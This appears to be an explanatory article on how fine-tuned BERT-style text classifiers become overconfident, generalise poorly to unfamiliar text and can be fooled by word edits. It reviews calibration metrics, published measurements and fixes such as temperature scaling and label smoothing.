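# Overconfidence, poor generalisation and adversarial vulnerability of BERT-style text classifiers

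## What a BERT-style classifier is and what its confidence means

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, for example as spam or not spam, as a favourable or unfavourable review, or as one of four news topics. BERT, a neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2018, changed the usual way of building one. Developers take a network already trained on billions of words of ordinary text and train it further on labelled examples of the task, rather than training a classifier from scratch. The resulting classifiers do well on standard tests and run on modest hardware. They also have three weaknesses. They can assign their labels higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies. They can be less accurate on text unlike their training data. And a person can change the label by carefully editing a few words without changing the text's meaning.

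A BERT-style classifier is a pretrained bidirectional transformer encoder with a small output layer, fine-tuned on labelled text.

### From a film review to a probability

A classifier with two labels, negative and positive, might receive the review "Slow to start, but the ending is wonderful". A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rare ones. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The tokenizer also puts a classification token, which stands for no word, in front of the text. If the task involves two texts, it puts a separator token between them.

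Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. This vector is the sum of three others, which represent the token itself, its position, and which of the two texts it belongs to.

The vectors pass through a stack of encoder layers, 12 in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets the weight of the other token's value, and the first token's new vector is the weighted average of all the values. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. BERT is called "bidirectional" because a token can draw on the tokens on both sides of it, so after a few layers the vector for "slow" can carry information from "but" and "wonderful" to its right. In GPT-style generative models, a token draws only on the tokens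 to its left.

Out of the last layer the classifier keeps one vector, the one at the position of the classification token, as a summary of the whole review. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, describes this as a bottleneck, because the other tokens and the intermediate layers hold useful information that the summary vector drops. The output layer multiplies the summary vector $h$ by a matrix of weights with one row per class and adds a constant for each class:

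$$z = Wh + b$$

The results are the logits, raw scores with no fixed range. Suppose they come out at −1 for negative and 2 for positive. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, so the positive class gets a probability of 7.39 / 7.76, or about 0.95. The label is the class with the highest probability, and the confidence is that probability. The classifier therefore labels the review positive with a confidence of 0.95.

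The confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 3 gives 0.95, a gap of 6 gives 0.998, and no finite gap gives exactly 1. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive factor changes the confidence but not the label, and temperature scaling, a method for correcting confidence, relies on this property. The softmax probabilities must also sum to one across the available labels, so this classifier labels even a soup recipe negative or positive because "neither" is not an option.

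### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the loss

The encoder's weights come mostly from pretraining, which needs no human labels. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and trained BERT to predict them from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and left the other 10% unchanged. They did this because the mask symbol never appears in fine-tuning, so a model trained to predict only at mask symbols would face a mismatch. They also trained BERT to predict whether one passage followed another in the source document. The text came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2,500 million words).

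Pretraining alone does not yield a classifier. Devlin and colleagues note that the summary vector does not meaningfully represent a sentence until the model is fine-tuned. To fine-tune it, they add the output layer and train the whole network on labelled examples, typically for three passes over the data. With two classes, the output layer's weight matrix has 2 × 768 = 1,536 entries, compared with roughly 110 million pretrained parameters. Their fine-tuning runs took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised chips.

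What fine-tuning minimises is the cross-entropy loss, the average over the training examples of

$$-\ln p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the human label on the review is positive, the loss is −ln 0.95, about 0.05. If the label is negative, the model has given the right answer a probability of just under 0.05 and the loss is about 3.05. Each training step shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this number.

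Cross-entropy is also the reason softmax outputs are read as probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the expected loss reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. In Roitman's example, 70% of a certain kind of email is spam. A model that assigns spam a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611, compared with 0.764 for one that assigns 0.9 and 0.693 for one that assigns 0.5. This result holds in expectation over all the texts that could occur, but fine-tuning uses only a finite sample of them.

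### The main models, and why they are still in use

BERT's successors keep its general design. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept the architecture but trained it for longer, in bigger batches and on ten times as much text, and dropped the task of judging whether two passages were consecutive. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gave each word separate vectors for content and position, which BERT adds together. *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) trained the encoder to detect which tokens a second network had replaced, instead of training it to fill gaps. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, which has 149 or 395 million parameters, was trained on 2 trillion tokens and accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with BERT's 512.

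BERT-style classifiers are tiny compared with large generative models, which can classify text from a plain instruction. The main reasons to use the smaller model are cost and control. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On whole film reviews, Claude was 96.5% accurate and RoBERTa 94.8%, but a million requests cost about 1,175 dollars with Claude and 33 with RoBERTa. On news topics, RoBERTa was ahead, at 94.6% to 91.4%. Stronger generative models have appeared since, so the accuracy comparison is already becoming outdated.

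The encoders were several times faster on short sentences. On the long film reviews, however, GPT-4o had a median response time of about 0.35 seconds, while RoBERTa, running on two ordinary processor cores, took 0.62. The speed advantage is therefore less clear-cut than the paper's abstract suggests, which puts the encoders' latency one to two orders of magnitude lower. Much smaller encoders can be far faster. *Joint or Per-Option?* (Stekel, 2026) reports a median of 14 milliseconds on 16 processor threads for an encoder with 17 million parameters, though that encoder chooses from options supplied with each request rather than from a fixed set of labels.

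Encoders also give an organisation more control, because it can run one on its own machines, freeze a version and reproduce an old decision. It also gets the logits. Valdes Gonzalez observes that commercial interfaces to generative models typically return only a label, or a likelihood that is not comparable from one version to the next. By Roitman's calculation, estimating a probability to within 0.10 by repeatedly querying the model takes about 97 samples. Easy access to a probability is therefore one reason to use these classifiers, which makes the quality of that probability worth checking.

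### The tasks and datasets

Research on BERT-style classifiers leans on a small number of English datasets.

| Dataset | Text | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | phrases and sentences from film reviews | negative, positive |
| IMDb | whole film reviews | negative, positive |
| Yelp | customer reviews of restaurants and other businesses | negative, positive (or one to five stars) |
| Rotten Tomatoes | single sentences from film reviews | negative, positive |
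| AG News | short news items | world, sport, business, science and technology |
| SNLI | pairs of sentences, the first a photo caption | entailment, contradiction, neutral |
| MNLI | similar pairs from several genres of writing and speech | entailment, contradiction, neutral |
| QQP | pairs of questions from the website Quora | same meaning, different meaning |

SNLI and MNLI are datasets for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Given "A man plays a guitar on stage", the sentence "A man is performing" follows, "The man is asleep" contradicts it, and "The man is famous" could be either true or false. MNLI and QQP, both sentence-pair tasks, have 392,000 and 363,000 training examples, while IMDb has 25,000 training reviews. SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes draw on the same pool of review sentences, so moving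 a classifier from one to the other is a weak test of how well it generalises.

### Calibration and the expected calibration error

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of all the predictions it makes at a confidence of 0.7, 70% are right. Guo and colleagues write this as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. A classifier whose confidence runs above its accuracy is overconfident, and one whose confidence runs below it is underconfident. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions. A single review is either positive or it isn't, and nobody can check a confidence of 0.95 against it alone.

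No finite test set allows a direct check of the definition either, because confidence is continuous and hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value. The usual way out is to sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare averages within each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

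The $n$ predictions are divided into $M$ bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and mean confidence. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) applied this measure to BERT and RoBERTa with ten bins.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews. On 80 of them its confidence is 0.95 and it gets 85% right. On the other 20 its confidence is 0.65 and it gets 60% right. Then

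$$\text{ECE} = 0.8 \times |0.85 - 0.95| + 0.2 \times |0.60 - 0.65| = 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09$$

Many papers multiply by 100 and would report this as 9. Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the error, so readers can't tell from the figure alone that this classifier is overconfident in both bins.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the classifier gets 15 of the 20 less confident reviews right instead of 12, it is underconfident on those reviews, and the ECE with ten bins is 0.10. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, that underconfidence partly cancels the overconfidence on the other reviews, and the same predictions give an ECE of 0.06. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes binned estimates as biased and highly sensitive to such choices. In a test of the generative model GPT-5.2, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found relative differences of up to about 13% between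 ten bins and twenty, because the model's confidence values bunched at a few points near the top of the scale. Fine-tuned classifiers can have a similar problem. Modern models tend to give high confidence values, so most predictions land in the last few bins, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains, and the remaining bins hold too few cases for a useful measurement. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that ECE also shrinks as the test set grows, even when the underlying calibration is the same. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore deserve little weight.

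A more serious limit is that ECE does not measure whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If 60% of the reviews in a test set are positive, a classifier that calls every review positive with a confidence of 0.60 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which labels a person should double-check. *Beyond ECE* (2026) points out more generally that ECE can be zero, with any number of bins, even when confidence is completely uninformative.

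The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as how often a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A coin flip scores 0.5, and so does the classifier that always gives 0.60. Conversely, a classifier can separate its predictions perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives 0.99 to its 80 right answers and 0.91 to its 20 wrong ones, a threshold of 0.95 catches every mistake and the AUROC is 1, but the ten-bin ECE is a poor 0.17.

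### Wrong confidence, unfamiliar text and deliberate edits

A classifier is miscalibrated when its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. This can happen on in-distribution text, meaning text from the same source as the training data, and on any other text. For example, a film-review classifier that is right on 85% of the predictions it makes with 0.95 confidence is miscalibrated, even if its overall accuracy is very high.

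Poor generalisation means that a classifier labels text less accurately when the text differs from its training data. Restaurant reviews would be out-of-distribution (OOD) for the same classifier because they come from a different source and contain different vocabulary and complaints. If accuracy fell from 94% to 75% on these reviews, that would be a failure of generalisation whatever happened to the confidence. If confidence fell with accuracy, to about 0.75, the classifier would remain calibrated despite being less accurate.

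Adversarial vulnerability is a classifier's susceptibility to texts that an opponent has edited to change its prediction. The opponent might take a review that the classifier labels correctly, replace "wonderful" with "marvellous", and try another word if the prediction stays the same. An edited text that changes the prediction but keeps its true label is called an adversarial example. It may look ordinary, but it differs from other texts because a search selected it for its effect on a classifier.

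A challenge set is a collection of test items built so that a suspected shortcut, a surface cue that happens to predict the label in the training data, gives the wrong answer. The items are deliberately difficult, but they are fixed in advance and the same for every model. Challenge sets are easy to confuse with text from other sources and with adversarial inputs. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) test models on each of the three separately, and they caution that challenge sets may not reflect ordinary shifts such as a change of genre.

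Accuracy on restaurant reviews is an average over texts chosen without regard to the classifier. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which an attack finds an edit that changes the prediction. It is closer to a worst-case measure, and allowing the same search more attempts can raise the rate but not lower it.

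## Why fine-tuned classifiers become overconfident

A classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. Once the correct class has the largest logit on a training example, accuracy on that example cannot improve, but widening the gap between the logits still lowers the cross-entropy loss. Fine-tuning therefore continues to raise confidence after it has stopped changing the predicted labels. Much of that extra confidence carries over to new text, where the classifier makes more mistakes.

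### How a falling loss raises confidence

With two classes, the loss on an example depends on a single number $g$, the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. The probability of the correct class and the loss are

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad -\ln p = \ln(1+e^{-g})$$

Widening the gap from 3 to 6 leaves the label unchanged, but it raises confidence from 0.953 to 0.998 and cuts the loss by 95%, from 0.049 to 0.0025. The slope of the loss is $-(1-p)$, which is about −0.047 at a gap of 3 and −0.0025 at a gap of 6. Further widening reduces the loss by smaller and smaller amounts, but the slope does not reach zero at any finite gap.

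Training can widen the gaps between a classifier's logits without making it any better at the task. Doubling every weight and bias in the output layer doubles all the logits, and therefore the gaps between them. If the classifier already labels all its training examples correctly, this lowers the loss on each one. It also doubles the gaps on texts outside the training set, including those the classifier mislabels.

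Mistakes on the training examples would limit this growth, because confident mistakes produce a high loss. If the classifier scores the wrong class higher by a gap of 3, the loss is 3.05, and at a gap of 6 it is 6.00. Suppose the classifier has the same gap on every text and is right on 90% of them. The average loss is then lowest when the gap is ln 9 (about 2.2), which gives a loss of 0.33 and a confidence of 0.90. A gap of 6 would raise the average loss to 0.60. So cross-entropy leads to calibrated confidence as long as the classifier makes mistakes on its training examples as often as it will on new ones.

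Fine-tuning tends to break that condition. A network with more than 100 million adjustable weights, trained on the same examples several times, can learn to label nearly all of them correctly, including some it would have got wrong if they were new. Too few mistakes then remain to stop the gap growing past 2.2, and confidence drifts towards the training accuracy, which is close to 100%. As Roitman notes, minimising cross-entropy does not guarantee that the trained classifier will be calibrated.

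### BERT and RoBERTa on familiar and unfamiliar text

Large pretrained encoders seemed likely to be overconfident. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that miscalibration worsened as classification error fell. BERT was larger and more accurate than earlier text classifiers.

Desai and Durrett tested the expectation on the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They compared these with two older networks, Decomposable Attention (DA), which has 382,000 parameters, and ESIM, which has 4 million. Neither older network was a pretrained language model, although both started from ready-made word vectors. Each model was trained on one dataset, then tested on held-out examples from it and on a different dataset for the same task. The dataset pairs were SNLI and MNLI for language inference, QQP and TwitterPPDB for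 paraphrases, and SWAG and HellaSWAG for common sense. TwitterPPDB counts two tweets as paraphrases if they share a link. In SWAG, a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence, and HellaSWAG is a harder version that exploits the statistical biases of pretrained models.

They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for at most three passes over the data, with early stopping based on development set results, and averaged the results of five runs. The ECE figures here and below are in percentage points.

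| Training data → new data | Model | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, new source | ECE, same source | ECE, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | DA | 84.6 | 57.1 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| | ESIM | 88.3 | 60.9 | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| | BERT | 90.0 | 73.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.2 | 78.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | DA | 85.9 | 83.4 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| | ESIM | 87.8 | 84.0 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| | BERT | 90.3 | 87.6 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
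| | RoBERTa | 91.1 | 86.7 | 2.3 | 9.6 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | DA | 46.8 | 32.5 | 6.0 | 40.4 |
| | ESIM | 52.1 | 32.1 | 7.0 | 19.6 |
| | BERT | 79.4 | 34.5 | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| | RoBERTa | 82.5 | 41.7 | 1.8 | 11.9 |

Desai and Durrett concluded that pretrained models are calibrated in-domain. The table supports this, since neither pretrained model had a calibration error above 2.7 points on in-domain text. Both were better calibrated and more accurate than the older networks on QQP and SWAG, but the older networks were slightly better calibrated on SNLI. The two pretrained models were also usually better calibrated on new text, most clearly on HellaSWAG, where RoBERTa's error was less than a third of DA's.

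BERT's ECE was nevertheless much higher on new text, at 7.0, 8.5 and 12.6, than on text from the training source, where it was between 2.5 and 2.7. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but Desai and Durrett also found the temperature that best corrected each model on each dataset. A temperature above 1 means that the original confidence was too high. BERT's temperatures were 1.20, 1.34 and 0.99 on text from the training source and 1.41, 2.91 and 3.61 on the new text, so it was overconfident on all three new datasets, and badly so on two of them.

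The Twitter results fit least well with the idea that pretraining protects against overconfidence. BERT's accuracy fell by less than three points between Quora and Twitter, but its ECE tripled, and ESIM had a slightly lower ECE on the tweets than either pretrained model. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, so BERT's mean confidence on Quora was at most 93%. If nearly all its calibration error on the tweets was overconfidence, as the temperature of 2.91 suggests, its mean confidence was about 96% on this unfamiliar text, higher than on the familiar Quora text.

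BERT's confidence did drop on HellaSWAG. By the same reasoning, it averaged at least 77% on SWAG and at most 47% on HellaSWAG, a fall of about 30 points or more, while accuracy fell by 45 points. The exact size of the calibration error on HellaSWAG is uncertain, because BERT's ECE was only 2.2 on the half that Desai and Durrett kept for development. For the other two pairs, ECE rises on the development halves as it does on the test halves.

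The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still cites the paper for the finding that BERT and RoBERTa are well calibrated after fine-tuning, but that is a fair summary only for text from the same source as the training data.

### Confidence during training

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, asked whether models become calibrated as they train. They used RoBERTa and T5, which pairs an encoder with a text generator, and varied six factors: dataset difficulty, number of training examples, number of training steps, number of trainable parameters, model size, and whether the model had been pretrained. The datasets were SST-2, MNLI, AG News and a collection of Yahoo questions on ten topics.

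They fine-tuned the model by putting each text into a template with a gap, such as "It was ___", and training the model to fill the gap with a word that stood for a label, such as "good" or "bad". The usual method adds an output layer instead. They measured ECE, and also recorded mean confidence separately for correct and wrong predictions.

Early in training, accuracy and confidence both rose but at different speeds, so ECE went up or down depending on which was rising faster. Later, accuracy levelled off while confidence kept rising, and ECE grew. Confidence in wrong predictions increased throughout. This would be expected from the loss, since widening the gaps on the training examples also widens them on texts that the model misclassifies.

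The number of trainable parameters had a similar effect. Chen and colleagues inserted small trainable modules, called adapters, into the network and gradually made them larger. Accuracy hardly changed, but confidence and ECE rose. They also tried training only a few extra vectors at the input, which constrains the model much more. As they added more vectors, accuracy rose along with confidence, and ECE fell, but the model still became more confident in its mistakes.

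Model size and pretraining had mixed effects on ECE. Larger versions of T5 had lower ECE on SST-2 and MNLI, where they were also more accurate. On the Yahoo questions, where accuracy had plateaued, larger versions of both T5 and RoBERTa had higher ECE. Pretrained models had lower ECE than randomly initialised networks and simple word-count models on SST-2 and AG News, but similar ECE on MNLI and Yahoo. Confidence in wrong predictions rose with both model size and pretraining.

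RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI was 85.9% accurate with a mean confidence of 96.2%. Its confidence averaged 97.6% when it was right and 87.4% when it was wrong. On ANLI, an inference dataset that people wrote in several rounds against a model, accuracy dropped to 29.8% while mean confidence stayed at 90.9%. RoBERTa was slightly more confident there when it was wrong (91.9%) than when it was right (88.7%), so a user would have gained nothing by trusting only its most confident answers. Chen and colleagues also fed strings of twenty random words to a RoBERTa fine-tuned on film reviews. It labelled them positive or negative with a mean confidence of 96.3%, compared with 98.3% on real reviews.

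They concluded that pretrained models "don't learn to become calibrated", because the models grew more confident whether their predictions were right or wrong. A model that was learning to become calibrated should grow less confident in its wrong predictions, or at least grow more confident in them only slowly.

The stronger evidence that RoBERTa was overconfident on MNLI is that its confidence exceeded its accuracy by ten points over the whole test set, and that ECE rose with further training. Its 87.4% confidence on its mistakes would not by itself prove overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated classifier can also be confident when it is wrong. For example, a classifier that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.86 and is right 86% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its mean confidence when wrong is also 0.86.

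### Why the two papers disagree

In a direct reply to Desai and Durrett, Chen and colleagues attribute the low in-domain ECE to high accuracy combined with uniformly high confidence. ECE alone could not have shown this, and Desai and Durrett did not report confidence on wrong predictions.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the two papers had very different levels of confidence on the same dataset, MNLI. Desai and Durrett trained RoBERTa on SNLI, so MNLI was unfamiliar text. The model was 78.8% accurate on it, and given its ECE of 3.6, its mean confidence was at most about 82%. Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI itself. Their model's accuracy was seven points higher, at 85.9%, but its mean confidence was at least 13 points higher, at 96.2%.

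The difference in binning does not explain this either, because mean confidence and accuracy do not depend on bins. Desai and Durrett used ten bins, and Chen and colleagues used a hundred, each holding the same number of predictions.

Longer training is a more likely cause. Desai and Durrett trained their models for at most three passes through the data, or fewer depending on development-set results, whereas Chen and colleagues kept training well after accuracy had levelled off. The studies also used different training data and fine-tuning methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training length. Still, the results are consistent if Desai and Durrett's models were well calibrated in 2020 because training stopped early enough. Longer training on the same data would probably have made their calibration worse.

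Chen and colleagues also found that calibration can improve on unfamiliar text when that text is easier. They trained RoBERTa on DynaSent, a deliberately difficult sentiment dataset, and tested it on easier Amazon food reviews. Accuracy rose from 78.6% on DynaSent to 85.5% on the reviews, and ECE fell from 17.1 to 12.5. However, confidence in wrong predictions rose from 88.1% to 92.1%. The usual rise in ECE on new text therefore depends on the new text being harder, so that accuracy falls more than confidence.

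### The choice and size of the encoder

Results from two models may not hold for pretrained encoders in general. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) compared five, each in a base and a large version: BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, XLNet (which learns to predict words in shuffled order) and ELECTRA (which learns to detect replaced words). They trained on IMDb and tested on Yelp, trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, and, as in the earlier study, trained on SWAG and tested on HellaSWAG. They ran each combination six times, with up to five passes over the training data and again with early stopping.

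All five encoders had higher ECE on the new source than on the old one. Their ranking was fairly stable across tasks, with ELECTRA always at or near the lowest ECE. ELECTRA also made the fewest errors and best separated its correct answers from its wrong ones by confidence. BERT was the worst calibrated on the old source, and XLNet deteriorated most on the new one.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that BERT suffers from its small pretraining corpus, which is 16 gigabytes against 85 to 161 for the others. For ELECTRA, they point to its training task, which has no artificial mask symbols and trains the model on every word in the text. Both explanations are guesses, because the encoders differ in many ways at once and the researchers lacked the computing power to pretrain versions that differed in only one.

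The large models had slightly higher ECE than the base models on in-domain text from IMDb and MNLI, but lower ECE on text from new sources, where they were also more accurate. On SWAG, the larger models were much better calibrated even in-domain. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as greater awareness of uncertainty in reasoning tasks. Chen and colleagues' account suggests a simpler explanation, that extra capacity lowers ECE when it still improves accuracy substantially and raises it when accuracy has little room left to grow. Accuracy on SWAG had room to grow, since the base models in Desai and Durrett's tests still got about one question in five wrong.

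### Measurements on newer encoders

DeBERTaV3 combines DeBERTa's design with ELECTRA's training task, so one might hope for good calibration. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) fine-tuned the large version on five tasks for five passes each. They kept the checkpoint with the best macro-F1, a score that resembles accuracy but gives every class equal weight. For the two intent datasets, they narrowed the choice to about twenty labels that always included the right one, which makes those tasks easier than they would be in use.

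| Dataset | Task | Macro-F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | requests to an assistant | 98.0 | 1.3 |
| TREC-6 | types of question | 97.1 | 2.1 |
| HWU64 | requests to a home assistant | 93.9 | 3.0 |
| FPB | sentiment of financial news | 87.0 | 11.1 |
| HateXplain | hateful and offensive speech | 70.3 | 14.1 |

The same encoder, trained with the same recipe, looks well calibrated on three tasks and badly overconfident on the two where it scored lowest. On HateXplain, it gave 54% of the test posts a confidence of at least 0.9, and 84% of those predictions were correct. We would expect this pattern across tasks if the network fitted its training labels closely on all five, but the right answer for new text was often harder to determine on the two low-scoring ones.

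Accuracy partly explains the pattern because it limits how overconfident a classifier can be. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so if all the calibration error is overconfidence, ECE cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. The classifier was 97.6% accurate on TREC-6, which limits its overconfidence to 2.4 points, and its ECE was 2.1. That ECE looks excellent but may be close to the worst possible at that accuracy, although it is a rough estimate based on only about a dozen mistakes among 500 questions. BERT's ECE on SNLI was 2.5, well below its limit of 10, so high accuracy alone does not explain Desai and Durrett's low figures.

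Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) likewise found that ECE hides severe miscalibration when most predictions are correct. They also found that fine-tuned transformers "remain markedly overconfident" compared with logistic regression, a much simpler classifier. In contrast, Iqbal and colleagues' logistic regression, which used word frequencies, was better calibrated than DeBERTaV3 on HateXplain (6.9 points against 14.1) but worse on the other four datasets. Logistic regression also minimises cross-entropy, and its logits can grow in the same way when there is little penalty on large weights. On the financial news and question datasets, Iqbal and colleagues' selection procedure chose the weakest penalty available.

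Emotion classifiers are worse calibrated than DeBERTaV3 was on most of its tasks. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two multilingual encoders to sort social media posts into joy, sadness, anger and fear, using ten datasets in five languages. The encoders' average ECE was 12.9 and 13.4 points when the test and training posts came from the same dataset, and 22.6 and 19.5 points when they came from different ones. The best temperature averaged 2.8, and a value above 1 indicates overconfidence. Piccolo and colleagues had weighted the loss to compensate for rare emotions, which might have distorted the probabilities, but removing the effect of the weights left calibration unchanged.

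The evidence for ModernBERT is more limited. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text, built on ModernBERT-large, that needed a temperature of about 2.15. Its developers trained it with a loss that measures only how well the scores rank one class above the other. This loss does not reward scores for matching real frequencies, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of cross-entropy.

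Some recent classifiers are fairly well calibrated after fine-tuning. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents an encoder that decides whether a generative model's answer matches a reference answer. Its raw probabilities were reasonably calibrated, but a temperature of 1.75 improved them, which suggests mild overconfidence. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), BERT models built for medical text and trained to spot inconsistent reports had an ECE of about 3 points if they had six or more layers. A version with four layers had an ECE of 16.5, so smaller networks are not necessarily less overconfident.

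## Methods for correcting confidence

Fine-tuning leaves the gaps between a classifier's logits wider than its accuracy on new text justifies. The correction that needs the least compute shrinks those gaps after training. Other methods change the training, average several predictions, or train a second model to estimate how often the first is right. Most of these methods work on text from the training source, but none reliably corrects confidence on text from other sources, where the error in confidence is usually largest.

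### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With logits of 4 and 1, the confidence at a temperature of 1 is 0.953. A temperature of 2 turns the logits into 2 and 0.5, which halves the gap and lowers the confidence to 0.818. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap and raises it to 0.998.

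Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number, which keeps them in the same order, so the predicted labels and accuracy do not change. With two classes, it also keeps texts in the same order of confidence, because it divides the gap between each text's two logits by the same number. The AUROC for separating a two-class classifier's right answers from its wrong ones by confidence therefore stays the same.

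Developers choose the temperature on a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the classifier did not see in training. They run the classifier on the set once, store the logits, and pick the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss. The two-class classifier in the earlier example has a gap of 6 between its logits on every text and is right on 90% of them. Its loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.2, so the fitted temperature is 6 / 2.2, or about 2.7, and confidence drops from 0.998 to 0.90.

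Temperature scaling reduces overconfidence by minimising the same loss that drove up confidence during training. The usual explanation, according to Mattei and Loureiro's *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), is that a single number is unlikely to overfit the calibration set. They caution that theoretical results on very large models suggest the causes of overconfidence are more complicated.

They also prove that exactly one temperature minimises the loss as long as the calibration set contains at least one mistake. If it contains none, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the correction pushes every confidence towards 1. A small set may contain no mistakes by chance. For example, a classifier that is 95% accurate has about an 8% chance of labelling 50 random examples without a mistake. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

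Platt scaling and matrix scaling are more flexible than temperature scaling. Platt scaling, for two classes, rescales the logit and adds a constant. Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds a constant for each class, so 20 classes require fitting 420 numbers instead of one. Both can change the predicted label. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of this kind that never does. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that temperature scaling worked better than matrix scaling, though later work has made matrix scaling competitive by restricting how freely its numbers can vary. Roitman still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective correction of a trained encoder.

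### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the target that the classifier trains towards. Ordinary cross-entropy rewards a probability of 1 for the correct class. Label smoothing sets aside a small share $\alpha$ and divides it among the other $K-1$ classes:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k, \qquad q_y = 1-\alpha, \qquad q_k = \frac{\alpha}{K-1} \ \text{ for } k \neq y$$

With three classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target for an example of the first class is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) instead of (1, 0, 0). The loss is lowest when the classifier's probabilities match this target, which happens when the first class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln 18, or about 2.9. Raising the confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the loss from 0.39 to 0.54, even though the predicted label is correct, so training no longer pushes the logits ever further apart. Label smoothing adds almost no computation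 to training, but changing $\alpha$ requires fine-tuning again.

### Scaling and smoothing on unfamiliar text

Desai and Durrett tried both methods, with $\alpha = 0.1$. They fitted each temperature on held-out text from the training source and applied it unchanged to the new source. The table gives BERT's ECE in percentage points and the best temperature for each dataset.

| Text | Best temperature | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, scaled | ECE, smoothed |
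|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (training source) | 1.20 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| MNLI (new) | 1.41 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| QQP (training source) | 1.34 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| TwitterPPDB (new) | 2.91 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| SWAG (training source) | 0.99 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| HellaSWAG (new) | 3.61 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 5.7 |

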